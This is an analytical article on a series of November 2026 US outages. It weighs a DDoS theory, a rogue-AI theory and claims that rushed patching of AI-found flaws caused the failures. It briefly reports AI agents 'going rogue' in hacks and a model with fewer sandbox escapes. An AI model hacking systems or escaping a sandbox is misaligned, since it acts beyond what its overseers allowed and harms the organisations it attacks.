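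People had also been reading about attacks by AI systems. In August, Reuters' *Trump's tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026) described criticism of the government's limited response to hacks by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. On the morning of the ground stop, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a White House task force had discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered attacks. The law covering the sharing of such information was due to expire in December.

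The two most disruptive failures, the Microsoft outage and the ground stop, happened before President Trump left for Asia on Monday, November 16, so his trip is weak evidence of a motive for a cyberattack. A hostile state might have wanted to embarrass him while he was abroad. He was going to a summit in Manila and then to Shenzhen, in China, to meet Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, whose governments the United States has often accused of hacking.

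Many people also distrusted the official explanations. Price and Cooper (2026), in *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked*, reported that even staunch allies of the president accused his administration of lying or hiding the true cause.

### The argument for a DDoS attack

The most developed public case for an attack appeared in Fortune on November 17. In *If it looks like a DDoS attack*, Andriani (2026) argued that the Microsoft, FAA and bank outages all looked like DDoS attacks, in which someone floods a service with traffic. Matthew Andriani is the founder and chief executive of MazeBolt, which sells tests of how well an organisation would withstand such an attack, so readers he alarmed were potential customers. Fortune disclosed his role and the company's business at the top of the commentary, and also that MazeBolt had commissioned the survey of 300 security chiefs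 that he cited.

Andriani relied most on the FAA's description of its failure. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had said that switches and routers "got overloaded with data", and officials had traced the overload to a newly installed device that repeatedly tried to connect. Andriani called this the "textbook definition" of a denial-of-service attack, because a flood of requests had overwhelmed equipment and blocked legitimate traffic.

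He also argued that three failures in five days, in cloud software, aviation and banking, formed a pattern that needed investigating. He wrote that organisations have an incentive to avoid the word "attack" because regulators, investors and customers will then ask how the attacker got through, while a "technical issue" is only a maintenance problem. He pointed out that finding no indication of an attack on the first day is different from ruling one out after a forensic investigation.

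His last point is his strongest, because officials began playing down the possibility of an attack within hours of the failure, and the FAA still had not found the root cause when he wrote.

The comparison with the FAA is much weaker. A DDoS attack uses many machines, and Andriani described it as a threat to "publicly accessible" online services. The air traffic network is not a public website, and the flood seems to have come from equipment at two sites inside it. To start the flood deliberately, someone would first have had to take control of a device on the network. That would be an intrusion, which is a different kind of attack and leaves different traces. The flood also began shortly after a technician turned the new device on, which would be an unlikely coincidence if an attacker had caused it.

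Some of his facts were already out of date. He wrote that Microsoft had blamed a network upgrade and had not published a full post-incident report, but he left out the preliminary report from two days earlier, in which Microsoft blamed a defective software fix. He also wrote that Chase had not explained its "technical issue", although on Monday evening the bank had blamed a software bug. He listed five banks whose customers could not get into their accounts, but only Chase confirmed an outage.

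Companies also have incentives to disclose an attack. A listed company that falsely denies one risks shareholder lawsuits when the truth comes out. At the FAA, the contractor L3Harris and the device's manufacturer, HPE, could each have escaped much of the blame by pointing to hackers, but neither did.

Andriani's advice to company boards doesn't depend on his theory. He wrote that an hour offline costs the same whether a faulty router or an attack causes it, and that executives should find out whether their own services would survive an outage.

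### How investigators tell a fault from an attack

In a DDoS attack, investigators would expect to find heavy traffic from machines with no good reason to send it. *August 27 TCRF DDoS Attack Postmortem* (Xkeeper, 2026) describes one such attack on The Cutting Room Floor, a wiki about video games. The attacker filled the server's network connection with meaningless data, whereas attackers often exhaust a server's processor by having bots request hundreds of pages. The site's traffic graph is mostly flat with one huge spike, and the hosting company eventually disconnected the server because the flood was affecting other customers.

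Larger targets have published similar evidence. Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, suffered a DDoS attack in June 2026. *Understanding the Recent DDoS Attack Against Read the Docs* (Fischer, 2026) describes the traffic patterns and the defences the site's engineers used. It came out in September, nearly three months after the attack, so the fact that no similar account of the November outages had appeared by early December doesn't prove much.

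Attackers also sometimes take credit. *Bluesky Hit by Second Major DDoS Attack in Months* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a group claimed responsibility when the social network Bluesky went down for hours in August. No group is known to have claimed responsibility for the November outages. That is weak evidence against an attack, since a foreign government would normally keep quiet and a boastful hacker might claim an outage caused by someone else's mistake.

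A fault can produce an overload that looks like a DDoS attack because devices automatically retry failed connections. When millions of phones can't reach their mailboxes and try again, the company receives a flood of connection attempts from its own customers all over the world. An engineer can usually tell the difference by checking whether traffic rose before the service failed, as in a DDoS attack, or afterward, as in a fault of this kind.

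Microsoft's outage fits the second description better because the extra load came from Microsoft's own rerouting and from requests that piled up after the servers failed.

The order of events is less helpful at the FAA, where the flood of traffic came before the old routers failed. The important evidence is where the traffic came from, since the network recovered once L3Harris blocked two sites.

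An attacker can also bring down a service by breaking in and, for example, deleting files or changing settings. To check for this, investigators look for logins from unexpected places, unauthorised accounts, malicious programs, and changes that don't match any scheduled work. They also look for causes other than an attack. If a change came just before the failure, reversing it ended the failure, and repeating it in a laboratory causes the same failure, they have little reason to suspect an attack.

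Some doubt remains even then, because a skilled intruder can erase logs or disguise sabotage as a botched update. Careful officials therefore tend to say at first that they have no evidence of an attack, without ruling one out. After the nationwide ground stop of January 2023, for example, Pete Buttigieg, then transportation secretary, said there was no direct indication of an attack but that he would not rule it out until he knew more (Snopes, 2023). Late that day, the FAA traced the failure to a damaged database file (WYSU, 2023). The hedged statements of November 13, 2026, were similar, so they are not a sign that officials were hiding an attack.

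### The evidence for each outage

The table separates technical evidence that outsiders can examine, at least in part, from bare denials.

| Organisation | Technical evidence made public | Denial of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A detailed report on the defect, the overload and the repair | "No indication" of malicious activity |
| FAA | The two sources of the flood, accounts from both companies involved and a reported laboratory test | "Zero evidence of anything nefarious" |
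| JPMorgan Chase | None from the bank; an FBI official reportedly traced the outage to a software release | "Not cyber related" |
| United Airlines | None | "No indication" of a link to cybersecurity |
| NSA | None from the agency; Clayton mentioned patches for PHP | None from the agency; Clayton denied an attack |
| Apple | None beyond the mention of an internal update | No cyberattack |
| Marriott | None | No sign of a cybersecurity problem |

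The evidence against a cyberattack is strongest for the Microsoft and FAA outages. Microsoft wrote its own report, but the report describes the sequence of events in detail and admits embarrassing mistakes in the company's testing. A company inventing a cover story would more likely have chosen something vaguer. Three organisations with conflicting interests have argued over the cause of the FAA outage, but all their accounts begin with the same installation.

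The evidence on JPMorgan's outage goes beyond the bank's brief statements. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, wrote that an FBI official, cited by Fox Business, had traced the outage to a software release the bank rolled out earlier that Monday. This account is third-hand and lacks details. If it is correct, someone outside the bank had looked into the cause, and a deliberate change set off the failure.

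That would also meet the first condition of the patching claim, although there is no evidence that the release contained a security fix. Monday is an odd time to change a bank's systems because it is busy. The bank may have needed an urgent fix, or its engineers may have considered a routine release safe.

The public has little evidence beyond the companies' own denials that the outages at United, Apple and Marriott were not cyberattacks. Those denials still have some credibility, because each outage affected ordinary services and ended within hours, with no reports of stolen data or a ransom demand.

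The NSA outage is the hardest to check. The agency is an obvious target for foreign spies, and its published statement did not mention an attack. The main evidence against an attack is Clayton's specific account of patches for PHP, which unnamed people supported. Spies inside NSANet would also probably have wanted to stay unnoticed, though a saboteur would have wanted the network to fail.

It is less likely that one attack caused all seven outages than that an attack caused any one of them. A single attack would have had to produce a defect that Microsoft dated to July, a flood from a device that a technician had just installed in Arkansas, and failed restarts on a separate classified network. Each of these has its own plausible explanation.

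### What officials said from November 13 to 17

*FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) added an update at 4:53 p.m. Eastern on November 13, less than an hour and a half after the failure began. The update cited a CNN report in which two law enforcement officials said preliminary indications were that the failure was not a cyberattack. No one could have finished a forensic investigation by then. The FAA mentioned only communication issues.

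Mullin told reporters that evening that there was no indication yet of a "nefarious attack" and called the failure "just a telecommunications outage as of now", according to ABC News' *FAA issues rare nationwide ground stop; no indication of 'nefarious attack'* (2026). Francis said Mullin had first assumed it was a cyberattack, but these quoted remarks don't support that. Mullin may have suspected an attack without blaming one for the outage.

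On Saturday, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford was more definite: "We see zero evidence of anything nefarious, and zero evidence of anything AI-related." *Mullin faces internal criticism over outage claims* (Stan, 2026) quotes this and reports that an FAA spokesperson admitted several days later that the agency had not yet found the root cause. The two statements are compatible, because Bedford was describing what investigators had found so far.

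Mullin first gave his figure of "98 percent certainty" on Sunday, when he was discussing only the ground stop. Asked whether a bad actor might have flooded the routers, he said "possibly", but then blamed "a 50-year-old system that we're trying to operate in today's world". He added that he would love to be able to blame a bad actor "because then we know who to go back and punch". This lends the official account some support, since an administration embarrassed by stranded passengers might well have welcomed a foreign culprit.

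Mullin kept the 98% figure as the list of outages grew, applying it to the whole series on Monday and repeating it to reporters on Tuesday and to Congress on Wednesday. If he had been 98% certain that each of seven unrelated outages was not an attack, he should have been only about 87% certain that none was, since 0.98 to the seventh power is about 0.87. He presumably meant "almost sure" rather than a calculated probability.

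Trump mostly talked about who was to blame. On Monday, before leaving for Asia, he blamed the ground stop on old technology and his predecessor, Joe Biden, according to MPR News' *Trump attributes nationwide grounding of planes to old technology, Biden administration* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump plays electrical engineer with wild explanation for air travel meltdown* (2026) quoted him saying that the Biden administration had wired "copper into glass". The failure did happen during a conversion from copper to fibre-optic cable, which is made of glass, but the technician installed the device in El Dorado almost 22 months into Trump's second term.

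Trump also denied responsibility and defended his attention to construction projects at the White House. WGAU's *Trump bristles at criticism over grounding of planes* (2026) reported that critics had suggested the building work distracted him. Price and Cooper reported that when he was asked in Manila on Tuesday whether the Chase outage worried him, he answered "It's life" and "things like that happen".

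Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who is also the national security adviser, took the question more seriously. Speaking in the Philippines the same day, he called the run of failures unsettling. In the broadest denial of the week, he said there was no evidence that hackers, criminals or another state were involved, or that the incidents were related. He said the outages were "different in their causation" and some of the known causes were "highly technical". Nava (2026), in *Rubio insists ‘zero evidence’ that widespread US tech outages, cyberattacks are linked*, reported that Rubio declined to speculate about whether AI had played a role.

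Rubio was about to travel to China for the talks with Xi and Putin, and accusing either government of an attack would have made them very awkward. That is a reason to treat his denial with some caution, but it doesn't explain why the companies and the FAA had already said much the same thing.

Jay Clayton was more willing than Rubio to suggest what the outages might have in common. In his CNBC interview on Tuesday, he blamed patching and upgrades and denied that the outages were a cyberattack or a foreign plan. Tucker and Toropin quoted him as saying that organisations know their legacy systems "have vulnerabilities", and that the systems "don't work well with new systems".

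Rubio insisted that the outages had separate causes, while Clayton described a shared one, but both could be right. If ten drivers crash on the same icy night, each crash has its own cause, but the ice makes all of them more likely. In Clayton's account, widespread patching and upgrading raised the risk of outages in the same way. He did not say how many of the outages it explained.

Mullin told reporters something similar that day, blaming "new technology" on top of "really old computer systems". He had put it quite differently on television the night before.

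### Mullin's remark about "super intelligence"

On Monday night, Mullin told the Fox News host Sean Hannity that he had spoken that day with "one guy in the tech industry". He would not name the man but said it wasn't Elon Musk. Many reports then quoted Mullin as saying, "I believe that it's the SI". *Trump Goon Drops New Chaos Theory After Speaking to 'One Guy'* (Neal, 2026) gave a longer version of the quote, in which Mullin was repeating his contact's words: "He said: 'I believe it's SI'".

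In the contact's theory, someone puts in "a program that's able to write codes", and the program starts fixing itself. Mullin compared this to a change order on a house, which revises the plans after building has begun. "When you change one thing in a house, everything else starts changing," he said. Under the theory, AI then overruns systems that weren't designed for its speed. Mullin said this "kind of makes sense to me."

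"SI" stands for super intelligence. The term usually means an AI far more capable than any human, but an executive order of September 29, 2026, directed federal agencies to use it for all AI. The administration would therefore call even an ordinary coding assistant "super intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter noted that the order did not change the legal definition. Neal pointed out that few people outside the administration use the term, so the contact may have said "AI" and Mullin may have changed it to "SI".

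Fortune published Lichtenberg's article under three different headlines. In the one above the text, the White House was "starting to admit" that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI". In the second, which omitted the word "rogue", AI was "breaking the internet". In the third, the browser title, Mullin floated AI as the cause, and this version is the most accurate. Bolt (2026), in *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack*, a report on the conservative site Townhall, took the same remark to be about problems with integrating AI.

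Mullin's remarks were not an admission about rogue AI. A rogue AI acts against the wishes of the people running it, whereas Mullin described a program that someone had installed to write and repair code and that had side effects. He was also passing on one man's guess rather than something he knew. In the same interview, he said he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack and called the incidents "all individually unrelated". Lichtenberg's own article concluded that Mullin's description sounded more like the companies' explanations than like a rogue superintelligence.

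It was not the White House's position either. Bedford had already denied that there was any sign of AI involvement at the FAA, and Rubio would not discuss it. Stan relayed a report by the news site Semafor that some officials were quietly criticising Mullin for his comments on the outages.

Gary Marcus, an AI critic and professor emeritus at New York University, welcomed the remark. He wrote on his blog that Mullin had finally broken ranks by acknowledging that AI might have played a part in many of the outages. He told Fortune, "I doubt we are getting full candor for these incidents", and that he had "the same intuition as Mullin's contact". Marcus had been stuck in Newark for almost 48 hours, partly because of the ground stop.

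Marcus's doubts about candour are reasonable for companies that have released only a sentence or two, but less persuasive for Microsoft, which had published a preliminary account of its mistakes. An intuition he shares with one unnamed person is not evidence that AI caused the outages. He seemed to accept that proof was lacking, since he suggested that outside researchers might look for it in public logs.

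The remark also doesn't support the patching claim, which is that people installed fixes too quickly after AI found flaws. The contact blamed AI that writes and changes code. Mullin's version the next day, about new technology on old computers, is vague enough to fit either explanation.

### The House hearing

On Wednesday, November 18, Mullin, Clayton and FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia testified at the House Homeland Security Committee's annual hearing on threats to the country. The hearing gave Democrats, who had just beaten the Republicans heavily in the midterm elections, a chance to question a cabinet member about the outages. All three said that the failures were unconnected and that no attack had caused them, according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*.

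Mullin said he was "98% confident" that foreign adversaries had not hacked the systems. He rejected complaints that the administration had not given clear answers and praised controllers for landing more than 4,000 planes safely after the ground stop began.

He also had to defend taking a government plane to a college football game in Louisiana on the Saturday after the ground stop, while many travellers were still stranded. He said that he had planned the trip for weeks so that he could take his nieces, and that he had paid for it. He argued that cancelling once the airspace was open might have suggested that officials were afraid to fly.

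At the time of the hearing, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Mullin's department that helps companies protect critical systems, had been without a Senate-confirmed leader since early 2025 and had lost staff in government cuts. A weakened agency is more likely to miss signs of an attack, which is one reason to want the companies' own evidence as well as the government's assurances. But the FBI was also looking into the outages, and Raia's testimony agreed with the other two.

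Clayton spoke more carefully to the committee than he had on television. He said that "based on what we know today", these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". He ruled out a "coordinated or state sponsored attack", which is a narrower denial than Rubio's and technically would not exclude an attack by a lone criminal.

Clayton's new description of the causes was broader than "patching". It covered the installation at El Dorado, Apple's internal update and the NSA's maintenance, and it would cover JPMorgan's software release if the FBI official was right. United and Marriott have never said publicly that anyone was making changes when their systems failed. Either he knew more about those two outages than the companies had disclosed, or he was generalising from the others.

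## What bank executives and the NSA reportedly told Congress

On Tuesday, November 17, the day before the House hearing, Jeff Stein reported in The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that attempts to fix AI-found flaws had caused the outages. The headline was "Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages", and a subheading added that AI itself was not causing the disruptions. Most later versions of the patching claim go back to this article.

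### What the three sources could know

Stein relied on three unnamed people "familiar with the private conversations", according to the extract in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026). Such a person could be someone who was in the room or an aide who heard about the conversation afterwards. Either way, the sources knew what the executives and officials had said, but not necessarily what had gone wrong inside a bank or on NSANet.

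The executives would normally have learned the cause from their engineers, so the explanation probably passed from an engineer to an executive, then to a lawmaker or an aide, and then to Stein. Qualifications tend to get lost in retelling, and "we think a patch may have exposed an older bug" can easily become "patches caused the outage".

Three sources are fairly good evidence that the conversations took place and that patching came up, but much weaker evidence that rushed patches caused the outages, because all three could have been repeating what the same few people said.

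Published accounts of the conversations don't identify a bank, an executive, an NSA official or a member of Congress. The headline mentions CEOs, but the article's opening sentence mentions only "Wall Street executives", who could include a head of technology or a bank's chief lobbyist. A head of technology would probably know more about a failed system than the chief executive, and a lobbyist would probably know less.

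The most detailed remarks came from a congressional official "briefed on the matter", who may have been one of the three. The official told Stein that AI models were finding "massive vulnerabilities", which made patching more urgent. The official added that organisations were trying to install "a lot of patches all at once", which was "more than the system was designed for".

It isn't clear which system the official meant. Patches don't usually overload a computer the way traffic overloaded Microsoft's servers. A large batch is more likely to overload the people who have to test and schedule it. The official may have been simplifying, or borrowing the language of Mullin's remark that day about new technology overwhelming old computers.

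Stein also quoted Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Calvin found the explanation partly reassuring because it meant there had been no attack, but he expected more trouble as better AI models kept finding more vulnerabilities. He was responding to the claim and did not offer separate evidence for it.

### Whether the claim covered Microsoft and the FAA

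Stein wrote that the executives and the NSA were explaining "this week's widespread tech outages". Taken literally, that excludes the two most disruptive failures, the Microsoft outage and the ground stop, which happened on the Thursday and Friday of the previous week. It covers the failures at JPMorgan, United, the NSA, Apple and Marriott, which had happened that week by Tuesday.

On an even narrower reading, the banks and the NSA may have been explaining only their own outages, which they were well placed to do. The extract on Slashdot is consistent with this, because JPMorgan and the NSA are the only organisations whose public explanations it presents alongside the private one.

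But people often use "this week" to mean the past seven days, so Stein may have meant the whole series. In that case, bankers and intelligence officials were also explaining a defect in Microsoft's gateway and a router in Arkansas, and they had no obvious way of knowing about either.

Even the narrow reading has a problem, because Stein referred to executives without limiting them to one bank, and JPMorgan was the only bank to confirm an outage that Monday. If executives from other banks took part, they were either describing smaller problems at their own banks or guessing about a competitor's.

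### How the story changed as it spread

Most outlets that carried the story the next day added no sources of their own. Stanciuc acknowledged that her publication had not independently verified the report. She also wrote that banks and agencies were reportedly hurrying because they knew attackers had similar AI tools.

Other writers made the story more dramatic. In the Daily Mail article *Inside the secret briefings*, Ibbetson (2026) called the private conversations "secret briefings" and the NSA officials "top spies". He relied on the same three sources, but his opening applied their explanation to the whole wave of outages, including those at Microsoft and the FAA.

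Tangermann wrote in his headline that the banks and the NSA "admit" that AI caused the outages. He also changed Stein's account of what the patches were for. Stein had described fixes for flaws that AI had found, but Tangermann described updates "designed to thwart future attacks by AI". The two descriptions overlap because attackers could use AI to exploit those flaws, but the fixes also protect against human hackers.

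The summary of Morrissey's *WSJ: Welcome to 'Bugmageddon'* (2026), a commentary on the conservative site Hot Air, stated that AI-driven bug discoveries "cause" the outages. It also used "Bugmageddon" to mean the outages, whereas The Wall Street Journal had used it for the large number of newly discovered bugs. The headline of the Associated Press overview by Grantham-Philips and colleagues said only that AI was "raising the stakes".

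Stein's headline left room for some of the confusion, because "AI-driven patches" could mean patches that people wrote because AI had found a flaw, or patches that an AI model wrote. A Slashdot commenter suspected that "AI-generated patches" were the larger problem. The extract on Slashdot doesn't support that interpretation, and Stein's subheading made it less likely.

Some commentators had already given the same explanation and took the article as confirmation. Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter, had argued on X on Tuesday that pressure to patch faster made fixes more likely to break things. At first she wrote only that what she was hearing "does not contradict" the view that most of the failures came from "screwy updates". Later that night, she pointed to Stein's article and wrote, "Sounds like this was, actually, the case."

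McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, wrote that her thread had drawn more than a million views and that the new reporting suggested she was mostly right. Kuo told his readers the next day that "the experts agree". Perlroth's argument made the claim more plausible, but neither she nor Stein had published technical evidence of any particular failure. Without that evidence, her general argument and a second-hand account of what executives said could both be wrong about what failed, even though they agreed.

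### Who had sources of their own

Drawing on his own reporting, Robert McMillan of The Wall Street Journal described an avalanche of patches and sleepless nights for IT staff in *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (2026). Firms that help clients after a cyberattack were so busy that they were turning some away. He argued that AI had made it hard to tell threats from the constant updates meant to deal with them.

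His named sources mostly tried to calm people down. Doug Madory, who analyses internet traffic at the technology company Infoblox, called the previous 36 hours "hysteria". When a friend wondered whether to change all her passwords, Iain Mulholland, the chief information security officer at Salesforce, told her to "calm down and carry on". Anne Neuberger, a former White House deputy national security adviser who now works at a venture-capital firm, treated very old systems such as the FAA's as a separate problem from AI.

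McMillan's reporting supports the patching claim's premise that many organisations were installing fixes under pressure, but none of these three people worked for an organisation that had failed.

Other people did blame patching for particular outages. The table leaves out those who were only repeating The Washington Sun.

| Date | Who | What they blamed on patching | How they could know |
|---|---|---|---|
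| Nov 17 | Unnamed person, to The Wall Street Journal | The NSA outage | Not disclosed |
| Nov 17 | Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence, on CNBC | The NSA outage, and failures elsewhere in general terms | Oversees the intelligence agencies |
| Nov 18 | A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team, to Forlini | The NSA outage and "banking outages" | Not disclosed; possibly from briefings |
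| By Nov 18 | Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, on X | "Some of the recent outages" | Runs a large security company |
| By Nov 24 | Brian Moynihan, chief executive of Bank of America, reported by Betz | Recent glitches at banks | Runs a bank that patches heavily |

The NSA part of the claim has the best support because Clayton gave his explanation publicly and in his own name. This part of the claim does not depend on Stein's article.

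The evidence for the part about the banks is weaker. Warner's spokesperson may have been relying on the same conversations Stein described. Of the bank executives, Moynihan came closest to confirming it publicly, but his remark wasn't about JPMorgan in particular.

Arora's company sells products that protect against attacks, so it benefits from widespread fear of vulnerabilities. He probably does hear from many customers about the number of patches they face. He did not say which outages he meant.

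A week after Stein's article, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* that former security officials and others had warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Their warning is a reason to take the claim seriously, but it is about patching in general.

### What Warner and other senators said publicly

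Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a similar argument the day Stein's article appeared. He made it in a statement from his office and a post on X, so the attribution doesn't depend on Stein's anonymous sources.

Warner said AI was making it possible to find vulnerabilities "across enormous numbers of systems at unprecedented speed". He said businesses and agencies therefore had to install fixes quickly, sometimes several at once, which could strain systems not built for such rapid change. He was tentative about the link to the outages, describing this as "what appears to be happening" in the statement quoted by The Hill's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner says AI contributing to network outages* (2026).

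IANS pointed out that neither Warner nor statements from the NSA and the FAA had established a common cause for the outages. The Hill wrote that Warner had "alleged" that AI contributed to them, which is a fair description.

Warner's committee oversees the NSA, so he is better placed than most people to learn what happened there, but he has no comparable access to JPMorgan. His office also used the occasion to promote a bill he had introduced with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, which would require safety testing of advanced AI systems. This gave him a political reason to emphasise the speed of AI over an ordinary cause such as a faulty disk, though it doesn't make his explanation wrong.

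Two days later, Warner was still arguing against more alarming theories, saying there was "no evidence this is an AI-generated attack" (Thompson, 2026, *Warner on recent tech outages*). Walsh (2026), in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors*, reported that he also wanted a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities. Both positions are consistent with his earlier statement, in which he blamed the rush to fix flaws and not an AI system acting on its own.

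Stanciuc reported that other senators and a new House bill also cited how quickly AI finds bugs. But some members of Congress were still asking for basic information. *Hawley calls for Congress to be briefed on outages affecting consumers* (Saul, 2026) reported on November 18 that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted a briefing. Schumer requested a review team the same day.

These requests suggest that the private conversations had reached only some members of Congress, or that others had heard the explanation and wanted more. Either is consistent with Stein's article, which did not claim that every member had been briefed.

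### Crosscheck's verdicts

The fact-checking site Crosscheck assessed Stein's article the day after he published it, in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026). It rated the main claim "misleading". As Crosscheck worded it, the claim was that bank CEOs and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches overwhelmed systems and caused the outages.

Crosscheck also rated as "unproven" two claims that it thought the article implied. One was that a new systemic risk, in which faster patching overwhelms old systems, had caused the wave of outages. The other was that officials had been more candid with Congress than with the public. Crosscheck's main objection was that public explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted the sources' account.

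That objection confuses whether the executives and the NSA gave members of Congress this explanation with whether the explanation is true. Public statements about the cause matter mostly to whether it is true. A bank can tell its customers about "a software bug" and tell a senator about a bad patch, and a reporter can still describe the conversation with the senator accurately. Evidence against Stein's reporting would be something such as a denial from a person who took part.

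Of the three public explanations, the FAA's is the hardest to reconcile with the patching claim, because the contractor was installing new equipment when the trouble began. If Stein's sources meant to include the ground stop, Crosscheck's point is strong.

JPMorgan's explanation of a "software bug" doesn't contradict the claim, because the bug could have been in a patch. The NSA's explanation of "scheduled routine maintenance" is Crosscheck's weakest example, because Clayton had publicly said the day before the fact-check that this work included patching. The agency's wording suggests that the work wasn't rushed, but it is consistent with a patch.

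"Unproven" is a fair rating for the claim about a systemic risk. It is also defensible for the claim about candour, although NSA officials may well have told Congress more than the agency said in its three public sentences. Clayton also said more than that on television. "Misleading" is too harsh for Stein's report of the conversations if the speakers were explaining their own outages, but it fits some of the later headlines better.

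### What the speakers stood to gain

The banks and the NSA had reasons to prefer this explanation. An organisation that breaks its own service while rushing to protect customers looks better than one that neglected old equipment or skipped a routine test. The explanation also shifts some responsibility to the AI models that found the flaws and to the hackers who might exploit them. The NSA could present its outage as a side effect of following its own October advice on PHP.

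In early December, PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) reported that banks were also growing frustrated at having to pay AI companies for protection against AI-powered threats. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, compared it to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". Executives who think this way may be quick to blame AI for an outage, and they might hope Congress will make AI companies bear more of the cost.

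But the explanation isn't entirely flattering, because it amounts to admitting that staff installed changes without making sure they were safe. It also raises questions about who approved them. A bank that wanted only to protect its reputation could have blamed a supplier. The NSA would also be taking a risk if it misled members of Congress, because the intelligence committees can demand its internal records.

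These motives are a reason to ask for technical evidence, but they don't show that the speakers made up the explanation. The explanation deserves more weight where the speakers were describing their own systems than where they, or the people who repeated them, applied it to someone else's.

No denial from the NSA or a bank, and no correction from The Washington Sun, had surfaced by early December. The lack of denials is weak support for the article, since banks seldom comment on private talks with lawmakers and the NSA seldom comments publicly at all. The closest thing to an official response was Clayton's testimony the day after the article appeared, when he did not say whether AI had found any of the flaws involved.

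## How a surge of AI-found flaws could cause outages

The patching claim describes a process that anyone can compare with public figures. AI models find flaws faster than people did, so software makers release more patches. Attackers have similar tools, which leaves organisations less time to install the patches. Staff then test less and make more changes at once, and an old system that could have coped with one careful change fails. There is strong evidence that AI is finding more flaws and that the number of patches has grown, but much less evidence that organisations have cut their testing.

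Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in the program a bank uses to check passwords, and the supplier releases a patch on a Tuesday. The bank would normally test the patch for two weeks, but its security team fears an attack within days, so engineers test it for two days and install it on Saturday with nine other urgent patches. The patch fixes the flaw but makes the program slightly slower to respond. Nobody notices until Monday, when traffic picks up, an old payments system times out waiting for replies, and customers can't make payments.

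### AI flaw-finding in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* listed Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase among the project's partners.

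All three had outages in November. They had probably spent months fixing flaws that Mythos had found in their own software, so there is good reason to think AI had added to their patch load. But this doesn't connect a particular patch with an outage, and other partners, such as Google, Cisco and Nvidia, were not among the organisations that had outages that week.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, gives a total of more than 10,000 serious flaws found after about a month of work by roughly 50 partners. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

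Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which many companies build into their own products. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's developers | 5,087 |
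| Patched by the developers | 629 |

More than 3,000 of the reported flaws went to developers without outside review. Developers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. A flaw without a patch can't cause a patching accident, so Anthropic's open-source work had given other organisations far fewer patches to install than the total of nearly 38,000.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, was more sceptical. It credited Anthropic with 442 of the 93,450 flaws published so far in 2026, or about 0.5%, and criticised Anthropic because its work had led to only 217 fixes. That number comes from a public list of individual findings, while the dashboard gives 629.

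In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the two sets of numbers and concluded that part of VulnCheck's criticism rested on a misreading. He also pointed out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. Flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products don't appear in Anthropic's count. VulnCheck's 0.5% is therefore a poor guide to the share of the year's patches that began with an AI discovery.

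Anthropic is not the only source of AI-found flaws, since an OpenAI model helped find the PHP problem that led to the NSA's October warning. The newest Anthropic model probably arrived too late to matter in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported its release only two days before the Microsoft outage.

### The April warning to bank chiefs

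On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest US banks to warn them about it. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they summoned the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, but his bank was already a Glasswing partner. Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, one of those summoned, blamed AI-driven patching for glitches at banks seven months later.

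Bloomberg placed the meeting at the Treasury's headquarters, while American Banker placed it next door at the White House. Bloomberg broke the story, so its version is probably right. The meeting may also have been less dramatic than the word "summons" suggests, because the bank chiefs were already in Washington for another event and American Banker's source said there had been "no rush to Washington".

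The meeting gave banks a strong reason to patch quickly. TJ Marlin, who runs a company that sells AI safety checks, told American Banker that officials were in effect saying, for the record, "You were told." His business benefits from such worries, but he has a point. After a personal warning from the Treasury secretary, a bank chief would find it much harder to excuse a theft through an unpatched flaw than an afternoon of failed log-ins. There is no public record of what the bank chiefs then told their engineers.

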